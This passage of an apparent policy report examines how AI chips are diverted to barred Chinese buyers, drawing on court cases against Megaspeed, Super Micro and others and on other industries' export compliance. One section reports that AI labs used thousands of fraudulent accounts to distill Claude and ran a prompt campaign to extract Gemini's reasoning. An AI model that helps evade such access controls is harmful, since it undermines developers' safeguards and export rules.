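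Small overlaps are also sensitive to chance. By luck alone, the same two lists could easily have shared 5 cases or 12, which would imply totals of 480 or 200 cases. The number of cases is also hard to convert into a number of chips, because two cases account for most of the known computing power.

It can also be hard to tell whether two reports describe the same chips. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that smugglers had brought in more than $1 billion of chips in about three months. Epoch AI couldn't establish how many of these were also part of the Supermicro case, although the newspaper's sources often mentioned Supermicro servers. The manufacturers have serial numbers that would show which chips were part of both.

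### Revenue from customers who broke Anthropic's rules

AI developers should find it easier to measure diversion than chip suppliers, because every request passes through their servers. Anthropic has published the most relevant figures. In the share prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, it attributed 5% to 7% of its revenue to customers who broke its rules. It repeated the estimate on 2 November in an amended version, which put revenue for the first nine months of the year at $33.242 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). The customers' share was therefore between $1.66 billion and $2.33 billion.

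Those billions cover breaches of any usage policy or commercial term, so they would include fraud by an American customer as well as use by a Chinese-owned company that hid its parent. Anthropic doesn't identify the customers or say how much of the money came from barred regions. The only figure specific to barred ownership is the executive's September 2025 estimate of "low hundreds of millions of dollars", reported in CNA's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. That estimate is too old to apply to 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was $2.545 billion, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026), so the company has since grown thirteenfold.

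The 5% to 7% also includes only customers whom Anthropic caught, a limitation it shares with the C4ADS count. If Anthropic had found half of the revenue from rule-breakers, the true share would be 10% to 14%. EconoTimes reported Anthropic's warning that the estimate could change as it discovers activity it had missed. Anthropic expanded its monitoring in August and September 2026 and expects the share to shrink, but warned that some customers could evade its safeguards or return through replacement accounts. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that third parties have got around its controls.

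The disclosure is still valuable because a company about to sell shares has little reason to exaggerate how much of its revenue comes from customers it must remove, and investors can sue it if it misleads them.

### What a rising number of bans means

In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. It reported banning 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many (Anthropic, 2026).

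| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

A rise like this can mean better detection, more abuse, or both, and the published totals fit each explanation equally well. If 12 million accounts broke the rules in each of the last two periods, Anthropic's detection rate would have risen from 12% to 95%. If Anthropic instead caught 70% of them in both periods, the number of accounts breaking the rules would have grown from about 2 million to 16 million.

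The number of accounts is also a poor measure of abuse. If a banned reseller opens ten more accounts and Anthropic closes them within the hour, the total rises by ten, even though the reseller may have hardly used the model. A customer who spends $10 million under a false name adds only one. Many of the 11.4 million accounts were probably free ones created in bulk, and counting them does little to identify who was behind the $2 billion.

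Anthropic may also have changed which bans it counts. Its reports for late 2024 and early 2025 (Anthropic, 2025; Anthropic, 2025) describe enforcing only the usage policy, which governs what people do with the models. The two later reports add the terms of service and the policy on supported regions. The earlier totals may have left out bans for using Claude from a barred country, or Anthropic may just have described those totals less fully. None of the four totals separates regional bans from bans for spam, fraud or other abuse.

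Appeals give some idea of how many bans were mistakes. The 42,000 successful appeals were only 0.4% of the bans, but most banned users never appealed. If the 10.6% success rate applied to all 11.4 million bans, about 1.2 million would have been wrong. The real number is probably between the two, because legitimate users are more likely to appeal than people who can quickly open another account. Some people who broke the rules also win their appeals, so not every successful appeal means the ban was a mistake. The success rate tripled in early 2026, so Anthropic may have begun banning people on weaker evidence.

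Grey-market prices for access to barred models are another rough indicator, since they should rise when access becomes harder to get. Ban figures from OpenAI or Google would be comparable with Anthropic's only if all three companies counted bans in the same way. The figures would be most useful if each company reported breaches of its regional rules separately, with the revenue involved.

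## What court cases and investigations show about the checks in practice

Court documents can help a supplier work out which of its checks failed, because prosecutors have to set out who signed which certificate and who inspected which warehouse. Estimates of the total flow of diverted chips don't include that detail. But an indictment contains only the prosecution's side, the US government can blacklist a company without proving anything in court, and newspapers often rely on unnamed sources. Most of the large AI chip cases were still open on 5 December 2026, so many of the details remain allegations.

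### Megaspeed and Nvidia's block list

The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed began as a spin-off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming business, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. GZERO Media reported that Megaspeed joined Nvidia's cloud partner programme in 2023 and named Alibaba as one of its "anchor partners". Nvidia therefore had good reason to ask early on who owned Megaspeed and who would use the chips.

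Ownership began to matter legally in November 2023, when the US headquarters rule took effect. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he remembered Megaspeed as a Singaporean company with Singaporean owners. Senator Ruben Gallego suggested that a holding company belonging to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head, had owned Megaspeed directly. Jensen Huang replied that he had never heard of the holding company, according to the transcript in Decoding Fox News (2026), *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*. US investigators have been examining Megaspeed's ownership for more than a year but haven't published a conclusion.

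Alibaba's role was much less secret. Megaspeed rented much of its $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Renting chips abroad to a Chinese company was generally considered lawful until November 2026, so a customer check that found Alibaba wouldn't necessarily have stopped the sale. More seriously, investigators suspect that some of the hardware itself went to China. GZERO Media reports an allegation that servers acquired by Megaspeed ended up at a technology company in Shanghai.

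US authorities opened their investigation in 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The block was voluntary. BIS can tell a supplier, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence to ship to a particular customer. Nvidia has said that it blocked Megaspeed without ever receiving such a letter about the company, according to Gioino's *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (2026).

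Nvidia deserves some credit for the block, but the order of events makes it weak evidence that the company's own checks worked. Nvidia has explained that inspectors couldn't get access to some of the shipments, but it hasn't published when this first happened. If it was in 2024, the company kept selling for months after a clear warning. If it was in June 2025, Nvidia reacted quickly, though perhaps only because officials had just asked for its records.

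More than $800 million of equipment with Nvidia chips still reached Megaspeed after the block, according to shipping records reported in The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm* reports that the equipment went to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, and that most of it was listed as containing Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced.

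These shipments may well have been legal. Neither Megaspeed nor its subsidiary was on a US blacklist at the time, and chips for Malaysia didn't generally need a licence unless the buyer's parent company was in China or another restricted country. So the records show that a voluntary measure failed, but not that anyone broke the law or that the equipment left Malaysia. Nvidia hasn't explained what happened, although the Times showed it some of the records. Server makers may not have known about the block, the list may have named only the parent company, or somebody may have decided to let existing orders through, and each of these problems would need a different remedy.

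The vetting of Megaspeed also involved a conflict of interest, because Jensen Huang had a relationship with Alice Huang while she ran the company. He testified that he learned of the government's investigation "sometime in 2024" but couldn't recall when he learned of Nvidia's block, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. His travel schedule for July 2025, the month after the block, included a dinner with Megaspeed and a separate meeting with its head, but the Times couldn't establish whether either took place.

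There is no public evidence that Huang intervened in the vetting. But compliance staff can hardly judge a customer freely if the chief executive is close to the person who runs it, and the board can't keep the chief executive out of the decision if it doesn't know about the relationship. Gallego said Huang had testified that he never told the board about it.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Supplying them with goods under US export controls now requires a licence, which officials will normally refuse. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited the "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion, Eastland and Diaz reported. BIS can list a company because of such a risk without finding that diversion has occurred. The Justice Department is conducting a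 criminal investigation but hasn't charged Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. The listing also covers a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which called it "erroneous".

Nvidia listed Megaspeed about 17 months before the US government did. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained about the delay and asked whether Nvidia knew its client, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Both complaints seem fair. A supplier can act on a suspicion much faster than a government, but during those 17 months nobody outside Nvidia could enforce its block.

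### Super Micro and the staged audits

Prosecutors have given their most detailed account of a supplier's checks in the case of Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 they charged three people with conspiring to send servers to China: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. A Southeast Asian buyer, called "Company-1" in the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, bought the $2.5 billion of servers at issue. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China in April and May 2025.

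Super Micro had several checks that should have caught the alleged diversion. Company-1 had to declare itself the end user, and the defendants allegedly supplied false records to support the declaration. As the orders grew, the compliance team put shipments on hold and started audits. Liaw and Chang then tried to get the holds lifted, according to the summary of the indictment in Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Chang allegedly helped control the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data centre space.

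If this account is right, the compliance team noticed the problem and asked whether the buyer had anywhere to run the machines, a question BIS also recommends asking. But the team lacked the power to keep an order on hold against a co-founder who ran business development, and more staff or better software wouldn't have fixed that. An officer who can go past senior management to the board would be most useful in this situation, provided the board doesn't include one of the people involved.

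An inspector who only counts boxes and reads serial numbers can't tell a good replica from a server. Prosecutors say the conspirators set out thousands of non-working replicas, with copied labels, where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its purchases. Super Micro's auditors inspected a warehouse with such replicas in August 2025, and the conspirators allegedly used some of them again for a Commerce Department inspection that December. An inspector can detect such replicas by picking ten machines at random and having them switched on, because an empty case can't run a program, let alone pass attestation.

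The stored servers should also have raised questions. These chips were scarce and lost value every time Nvidia released a new generation, so a genuine cloud company would want to rent them out as soon as possible. A buyer can have a good reason for keeping servers in boxes, such as a delay in getting power, but thousands of idle servers warrant an explanation and probably a second visit.

Even a perfect audit in August would have come about three months too late for the $510 million of servers and could only have stopped later orders. Suppliers therefore benefit more from inspecting early deliveries before they release the rest of a large order, which limits the loss to the first batch.

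Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His sentencing is scheduled for September 2027. Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang hasn't appeared in court. Sun's plea is strong evidence of a scheme, but it doesn't prove that Liaw and Chang directed it or that anyone lifted the compliance holds for a corrupt reason. Prosecutors haven't charged Super Micro, which presents itself as a victim of the deception and said in August that its current senior leaders hadn't known about it.

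The indictment doesn't name Company-1. Bloomberg identified it in May 2026 as OBON, a Bangkok company linked to Thailand's national AI initiative, and reported that Alibaba was among the final customers, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. Alibaba said it had no business ties with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers, and had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Reuters couldn't reach OBON. If Bloomberg is right, the buyer, unlike the unknown small customers that researchers invent for covert tests, had the kind of official connection that would reassure most people doing a customer check.

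### Seventy-four servers from Taiwan

In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people with smuggling 74 servers containing Blackwell chips to China. The servers were worth nearly $40 million. One of the nine worked for Nvidia, and prosecutors also accused the group of working with staff at Super Micro.

Nvidia's end-use certificates and inspections should have caught such a scheme. But according to GZERO Media, the New York Times found that these checks often fell to local salespeople at Nvidia and Super Micro, who had an incentive to sell. Prosecutors have accused some of the inspectors of conspiring with the smugglers. The charges are unproven, but even an honest salesperson faces the kind of conflict of interest that distorted the pollution audits in Gujarat.

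The case also undermines an argument that Jensen Huang made repeatedly in 2025. He told members of Congress that the systems were too large to move easily between countries, and told reporters in Taipei that a Blackwell system weighed nearly two tonnes. But freight companies move two-tonne cars every day, and according to the Times, the Taiwanese group allegedly sent its servers by sea, by air and by lorry from Hong Kong. Huang's mistake may have mattered in practice, because a supplier that thinks its product is too heavy to smuggle has less reason to look for smuggling.

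Authorised sellers have also come under suspicion. On 30 June 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port of Keelung detained the general manager of Albatron, an authorised distributor of American technology brands, on suspicion of smuggling Super Micro servers to restricted markets, according to *Albatron GM detained in Nvidia-linked Supermicro smuggling probe* (Chen, 2026). It is unclear whether this case is connected to the indictment in August. The detention proves very little about Albatron, but a server maker that trusts a distributor because it is authorised is relying on a check it made when the relationship began.

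### The Texas case and buyers inside the United States

Federal investigators in Texas broke up another alleged smuggling ring in 2025. Its members had removed Nvidia's labels from $160 million worth of chips bound for Hong Kong and China, according to GZERO Media. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty, while other defendants still faced charges. The department alleged that buyers had falsely claimed the chips were for customers in the United States or in permitted countries.

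The check that mattered here was therefore on buyers who claimed that the chips would stay with permitted users. A seller doesn't need an export licence to deliver a server to Texas, so it has less reason to ask about the final user. The GAO's investigators exploited the same weakness when they posed as domestic buyers of military components. Nvidia's new monitoring requirement for foreign neoclouds doesn't cover this route. A law requiring location checks on chips before export might also miss a chip that the seller believed would stay in the country.

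Removing a label hides goods from customs officers and freight companies, but doesn't change a serial number stored in the chip. If investigators recover the chip, the manufacturer can usually use that number to work out whom it sold the chip to, but by then the chip is normally in China.

### The size of the compliance team

About three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on its global trade compliance team, according to the New York Times. The newspaper also calculated that Nvidia has spent more on lobbying in Washington since 2022 than on expanding the team.

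Both figures have limitations. The Times based its analysis partly on job listings and LinkedIn profiles, which can miss people. Nvidia's lawyers, finance staff and regional offices also do some of the work, and Huang told the Senate that the company's legal and finance departments were strong. A large compliance department can also do little, as the experiments with banks suggest. The lobbying comparison is some evidence of priorities, but it uses total spending on one activity and only the growth in spending on the other.

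Still, three dozen people can't inspect many sites. If ten of them did nothing but inspections, and each completed one a week for 45 weeks a year, they would make 450 visits. That might cover the largest buyers once but leave little time for return or unannounced visits. This would help explain why the company relied on salespeople.

In spring 2025, after Singapore's police had charged three men over shipments of Nvidia technology to Malaysia, the researcher Gregory Allen asked Nvidia for a briefing. Four executives told him that the company checked whether customers had the electricity to run the chips, where they were incorporated, who was backing them and whether they had Chinese owners. Allen, who took notes, recalled that "they claimed to have a compliance regime that made smuggling impossible". The questions are sensible, but no set of questions could make smuggling impossible.

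Nvidia tightened its checks before the crisis of November 2026. That July, *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) reported that the company had cut its list after sending inspectors and phoning customers to check that their businesses were genuine. Some of the removed customers may have been honest. But if visits and phone calls could identify doubtful customers in 2026, Nvidia could probably have found some of them earlier the same way.

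### How Nvidia answers

Nvidia's main defence is that it broke no law. In a prepared statement for House lawmakers on 1 December 2026, Huang said he believed the company had complied with all export control laws and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed hadn't diverted chips. Gioino quotes Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, as saying that Huang had agreed by the end of the 11-hour session that some Nvidia chips had reached China. Two days later Huang told the Senate, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

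A company can obey the law and still lose chips to a customer who deceives it, so this admission doesn't contradict the defence. The admission is harder to reconcile with Huang's statement in November 2025 that Nvidia had found "no diversion". Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying to the public and investors. He answered that the company's investigations at the time had led it to believe Megaspeed wasn't diverting chips. That may be true, but prosecutors had already charged people with smuggling Nvidia's products when he made the statement, so it was much too broad.

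The Republican majority on the House committee reported that Huang couldn't recall or didn't know what due diligence Nvidia had done on Megaspeed, or why it had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, testified the next day. Lawmakers said afterwards that he had contradicted Huang and left them doubting how rigorous Nvidia's compliance was, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Both House sessions were closed, so for now the public has to rely on summaries from lawmakers, several of whom are strong critics of Nvidia.

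The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas* reports that the department has subpoenaed Nvidia but treats it as a witness rather than a target, citing people familiar with the investigations. Attorney General Todd Blanche said he had no reason to call Nvidia "anything but a good corporate citizen". This is good evidence that prosecutors weren't preparing to charge the company in early December, but it isn't evidence that the checks were good, because weak checks aren't usually a crime.

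Nvidia also argues that a start-up's plan to grow quickly isn't a red flag. Huang made a related point at the Senate hearing about the dinner in late 2023 where he met Alice Huang. Nvidia had organised it for new cloud customers, and he said that almost all the executives there came from young companies. The argument is reasonable up to a point, because the whole neocloud business is new and a supplier that refused every young company with large plans would have refused many honest ones.

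One of BIS's red flags is a customer that never bought such chips before October 2022, which describes every cloud company founded in 2023. But an unknown company that buys billions of dollars of equipment soon after its founding deserves more questions than most of these companies. Nvidia would have a strong answer to criticism of its checks if it published what it asked Megaspeed and when.

Nvidia's remaining argument is that the rules kept changing. Daniel Newman, who runs the analysis firm Futurum Group, told the Times that Nvidia had done its best in an industry where "checking the box was sufficient", and that regulators should say exactly what they want. The rules on renting chips to Chinese companies were unclear for years, and the government approved and restricted various weaker chips in turn. This helps Nvidia's case on Alibaba's use of Megaspeed's data centres, but helps little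 with the Super Micro and Taiwanese cases, because moving a Blackwell server to China without a licence was illegal throughout.

Nvidia has a stronger case when it complains that nobody warned it. According to the company, officials had suspected Megaspeed since 2024 but sent no "is informed" letter. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, has told the Commerce Department to preserve its records and asked for a list of all such letters since January 2025. If the department did withhold its suspicions, perhaps to protect the investigation, Nvidia had to judge Megaspeed without the most important fact about it.

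### Distillation through false accounts

The best-documented cases involving AI models come from the developers. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and concluded that they were using the answers for distillation. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, about 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. It later reported distillation by Alibaba as well.

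Anthropic's regional rules barred all three companies, yet its sign-up checks let through about 24,000 accounts used in these campaigns. Monitoring eventually caught the accounts, but only after their users had collected millions of answers.

Low average use per account may explain why it took so long. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, or 22 a day if spread over a month, which a busy office worker might send. A limit on each account strict enough to catch such use would annoy many paying customers, so Anthropic had to find the pattern across accounts. It did not begin identity checks until two months after it published these findings.

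In February 2026, OpenAI told the House committee on China that people linked to DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions, including by sending requests through third parties that hid the requests' origin. Google reported the same month that it had detected a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to make its Gemini model reveal how it reasons. It said its systems had recognised the campaign as it happened and reduced the damage. If so, this is a rare public example of monitoring that worked in time, but only Google was in a position to judge.

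These numbers can't show which developer has the best checks, because one prompt that produces a long chain of reasoning may be more useful for training than a hundred short answers, and a developer that looks harder for abuse will report more of it. The developers also have a stake in these accusations, because they compete with the companies they accuse, and an account of theft supports the case for export controls, which Anthropic favours. But they hold the logs, and falsely accusing a named company would be risky.

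DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the companies Anthropic accused, did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about its report. DeepSeek had responded to an earlier accusation in a paper published in *Nature* in September 2025. It wrote that the data for its base model came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so its model might have learned from them indirectly. This could plausibly explain some similarity between models, but not the alleged use of thousands of false accounts, which the paper was not written to address.

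An independent examiner could settle much of the dispute by comparing a developer's logs with the accused company's training data, but neither side has an obvious reason to allow this. Distillation through false accounts clearly breaks a developer's terms. Which laws it breaks is less certain, so a criminal court may never hear the evidence.

### Orders that never shipped

Prosecutors have described one case in which the checks on chips worked. In October 2023 an American buyer, supposedly acting for a company in Thailand, ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained restricted chips, from a Californian manufacturer for about $170 million. The buyer signed a certificate that the servers weren't going to China, and later paid more than $20 million towards the order, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*.

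The certificate didn't stop the order, evidently because the buyer was willing to sign whatever was required. In January 2024 the manufacturer noticed that an email about its compliance review had gone to someone at a China-based company but to nobody at the Thai one, and called this "odd". The chip designer then tried and failed to confirm the end user in Thailand. The manufacturer put the order on hold and refunded the money, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. CRN describes a smaller order of 232 servers for about $62 million, which may have been part of the larger one.

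Nvidia told CRN that the case shows "that our due diligence process works well". It did work in this instance, because the supposed user was contacted directly instead of the papers being trusted, but the buyers made it easy by copying the wrong person into an email. The same man came back in April 2024 with an order for a different Thai company, and the manufacturer took a new end-user certificate from him. That order failed too, though it is a little worrying that he got that far. A supplier needs to block the person behind a suspicious order as well as the company named on it.

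Even this success became public partly by luck because, according to CRN, the case began when somebody sent BIS an anonymous tip with screenshots of the emails. Without the tip, the only trace might have been a refund and a few messages in the two companies' files. Most refused orders probably end that way. A buyer who can't answer a question about electricity supply stops replying, and nobody can tell whether that buyer was a smuggler or a real company that ran out of money.

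Court records therefore make checks look worse than they are. Suppose smugglers place 100 orders and suppliers stop 90 of them. If prosecutors later bring charges over six of the ten orders that got through and one of the 90 that didn't, the checks failed in six of the seven cases the public sees. The apparent failure rate is 86%, but the true rate is 10%. With different invented numbers, the same seven cases would fit a true failure rate of 90%.

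The cases that reach court are unusual because investigators are more likely to notice large schemes, careless conspirators and groups with an informant. A small buyer who diverts 20 servers and tells nobody, or a scheme so well run that its paperwork still looks perfect, may never appear in an indictment.

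## How other industries policed themselves against illicit trade

The court cases on AI chips are recent, and most are still open. Other industries have tried for decades to keep their goods from barred buyers, so officials and researchers have had more time to find out what worked. The closest comparison is ordinary chips, which fall under the same export regulations and reach buyers through similar distributors.

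### Ordinary chips in Russian weapons

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies restricted chip exports to Russia, but American chips kept turning up in the wreckage of Russian missiles and drones. By February 2024, Ukraine's anti-corruption agency had documented 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72% of them American, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024). The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said that AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments had made over 40% of nearly 2,500 recovered parts, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate panel calls for chipmakers to boost export compliance, scrutinize distributors* (2024). The subcommittee spent a year examining how the four companies checked their buyers.

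The chip companies had no common code, but each had its own rules, some of which went beyond the law. According to *Statement of Shannon Thompson* (2024), Texas Instruments stopped selling to Russia before it had to, and it screens more than 4 million orders a year, when the customer places the order and again just before shipment. AMD has distributors and foreign customers sign a yearly letter promising not to pass its products to barred buyers, according to *Testimony of Tiffany Scurry* (2024). Lincoln Daily News reported in *Senate panel to hold hearing on use of US chips* that Intel's contracts require customers and distributors to follow the export rules.

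Analog Devices went furthest, forbidding its distributors to sell to resellers, brokers and freight forwarders, although such sales are legal. According to *Testimony of Michelle Stout* (2024), the company has refused about 5,000 actual and potential customers under this policy and its red-flag checks. None was on the US Entity List when the company blocked it, but some have since been added. A careful seller can evidently spot some bad buyers before the government names them, though the company admits that many of the 5,000 were probably honest.

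The four companies mostly checked themselves. BIS recommends that exporters audit their whole compliance programme every year, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that none of them did. AMD said it hadn't audited its compliance department since the invasion because it had identified no specific problem, which is a poor reason because audits are meant to find problems. Texas Instruments reviewed fewer than a third of its 15 compliance sites in about 20 months. BIS also reviews companies' compliance plans free of charge, but in two years it reviewed only four plans from semiconductor-related companies, none of them from the four companies investigated.

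Checks on distributors were also weak. Texas Instruments and Intel did not routinely audit their distributors' export controls, while AMD and Analog Devices audited only some of theirs each year. In July 2023 an informant sent Texas Instruments the names of parts supposedly on their way to Russia, with photographs of the boxes. The company blocked the buyer, a customer of its largest distributor, but did not audit the distributor.

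Outside investigators offered the companies useful evidence. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that examines captured weapons, sends manufacturers "trace requests" asking when they made a particular chip and whom they sold it to. Investigators can use the answer to identify the buyer who diverted it. Texas Instruments had received more than 100 of these requests since August 2022 and, as of July 2024, had apparently sent back no findings. Analog Devices hadn't engaged with any of its 20 by March 2024. Intel answered 31, but more than two thirds of its answers took at least six months. Once, when investigators asked about distributors, Intel just pointed them to the public list on its website.

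AMD replied within three to four months and gave manufacturing dates and, where it had them, the distributor and intended user. Scurry testified that many of the recovered chips were mismarked or counterfeit, which can make tracing impossible. AMD was talking with US officials and an institute linked to Ukraine's armed forces about how to test such chips, possibly at an embassy (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

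In early 2024, BIS gave the companies customs data to compare with their sales records. All four found risky buyers in their distribution chains and took steps to stop the sales. They could have acted sooner, because similar data had been available for months. The KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv, had used it for a report in June 2023. Several banks then contacted the institute for help in finding suspicious payments, but no chipmaker did. This is probably because banks have a legal duty to look for money laundering.

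Trade figures suggest that many chips were diverted despite the companies' controls, but they don't show who was at fault. The four companies' combined exports to Kazakhstan were more than 550 times higher in 2023 than in 2021, and their exports to Armenia were nearly 12 times higher. AMD pointed out that 18 of the 27 figures in the subcommittee's chart included none of its products. The increases also started from small numbers, and far more chips went to China and Hong Kong, though the four companies' exports there fell over the same period.

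The companies' main defence was that many of the recovered chips were old. Thompson testified that Russia was using parts that Texas Instruments had started selling as early as 1993, and that the company had sold more than 100 billion chips in 2021 and 2022. Some chips cost a few cents, and US officials have described Russians taking chips out of refrigerators and dishwashers. A manufacturer can do very little about chips it sold before the war. Stout also complained that the government's warnings were often incomplete, anonymised or in a foreign language, and asked for the names of suspect companies before they reached the Entity List. Nvidia has a similar complaint about Megaspeed.

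Not all the foreign parts in Russian drones are old stock, though. A drone that Ukraine shot down in August 2026 contained 12 foreign parts with readable dates, seven of them from 2026 and none from before 2024, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (2026). More than 80 other foreign parts in the drone had no readable date, so they could include old stock. The newspaper attributes the 2026 parts it describes to CTS, Vishay and STMicroelectronics, not to the four companies in the Senate inquiry. *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) reports that Russia's newest drones also contained Texas Instruments and Analog Devices parts, but doesn't date them.

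Penalties have been light. Between January 2025 and November 2026, BIS imposed six corporate penalties over exports to Russia, totalling $5.6 million, according to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026), which cites the law firm Gibson Dunn. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Blumenthal (2024) partly blamed BIS for the gaps in the companies' programmes because it had not made certain measures compulsory.

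Five Ukrainian victims of Russian attacks sued Texas Instruments, Intel, AMD and the distributor Mouser in Texas, arguing that the companies had ignored warning signs about where their chips were going. The companies replied that a manufacturer isn't liable for a foreign army's attacks, and that the claimants hadn't identified which parts were in which missile (RBC-Ukraine, *US tech giants fight lawsuit claiming their chips power Russian strikes*, 2026). A judge dismissed the claims on 1 July 2026 but let the claimants try again (Brewer, *Ukrainian Civilian Suit Against Semiconductor Cos. Dismissed*, 2026). The companies asked for another dismissal in August (Brewer, *Ukrainians Still Can't Tie Cos. To Russian Missiles, TI Says*, 2026).

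AI chips should be much easier to control than these, because a supplier can afford to investigate the buyer of a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, but not the buyer of a ten-cent chip. The experience with distributors is a closer match, because most of the diversion seems to have happened among their customers, whom the manufacturers weren't monitoring. An AI chip supplier could avoid one of the failures at little expense by promising to answer trace requests within a month.

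### Leybold after the Iraqi nuclear programme

Leybold, a German maker of vacuum pumps and furnaces, supplied nuclear programmes in Iraq, Pakistan and South Africa during the 1970s and 1980s. According to *Creation of Leybold's Internal Compliance System* (Albright, 2002), its staff seem to have known that Iraq wanted one foundry for nuclear weapons, though Iraq never bought it. Leybold denied knowingly supplying weapons programmes, and investigations in Germany and the United States led to no successful prosecutions. But it lost business in Japan and the United States because of the bad publicity. In December 1991 the UN's nuclear inspectors named Leybold among the makers of equipment in Iraq's uranium enrichment programme (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

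By then Leybold had replaced its management and dismissed some employees, including a very senior official. In March 1992 its board announced a charter that put preventing the spread of nuclear weapons above sales. Under the charter, Leybold would refuse even a legal export if it had reason to believe that the customer would use the product for nuclear weapons or the missiles to carry them. It would also refuse sales inside Germany if the goods seemed likely to be passed on to such a project. That precaution would have helped against the GAO's investigators and the buyers in the Texas chip case.

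Leybold's staff had to fill in a form at each major step of an order, from price request to shipment. One form had 26 questions, such as whether an intermediary was involved, whether the customer was offering unusually good terms, and whether Leybold's engineers could enter the rest of the customer's plant. The shipping department couldn't release anything until the export control office had signed the last form. That office answered to the chairman, who under German law was personally responsible for the company's exports. Super Micro's compliance team had less protection if prosecutors are right that a co-founder tried to get the team's holds lifted.

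No outside auditor checked Leybold's system, but the company consulted German and US officials about doubtful orders and refused an order if either government still had concerns. By 1993 the office had dealt with about 3,500 cases and turned down many. Leybold refused to sell an Israeli nuclear research centre spare parts for about 100 pumps it had supplied over 20 years, although the sale was legal under German law. The centre replied that it could get compatible parts nowhere else. Leybold also refused to start up a furnace it had already sold to India's nuclear fuel complex, and had to pay a substantial penalty for breaking the contract. The policy cost the company tens of millions of Deutschmarks in lost business.

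Buyers who were refused tried again under other names. After Leybold turned down an Indian order, a trading company in Bangkok sent the same request, and then so did a firm in Moscow. Leybold recognised both because it kept a database of requests. Its export control chief said this happened "more than once". The man behind the suspicious Thai server order in 2023 did much the same.

Albright considers Leybold a useful model, though some US officials called it hypocritical. His account relies heavily on the company's staff and documents, and nobody has measured how much equipment the system kept out of weapons programmes. Leybold's case does show that a company can refuse profitable legal sales for years and survive, though its management had an unusually strong reason to refuse them because the scandal had already driven away customers. In 2017 the company was still asking for end-user declarations,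 and it warned that buyers from certain regions were trying to get parts through third parties in other countries (Leybold, 2017).

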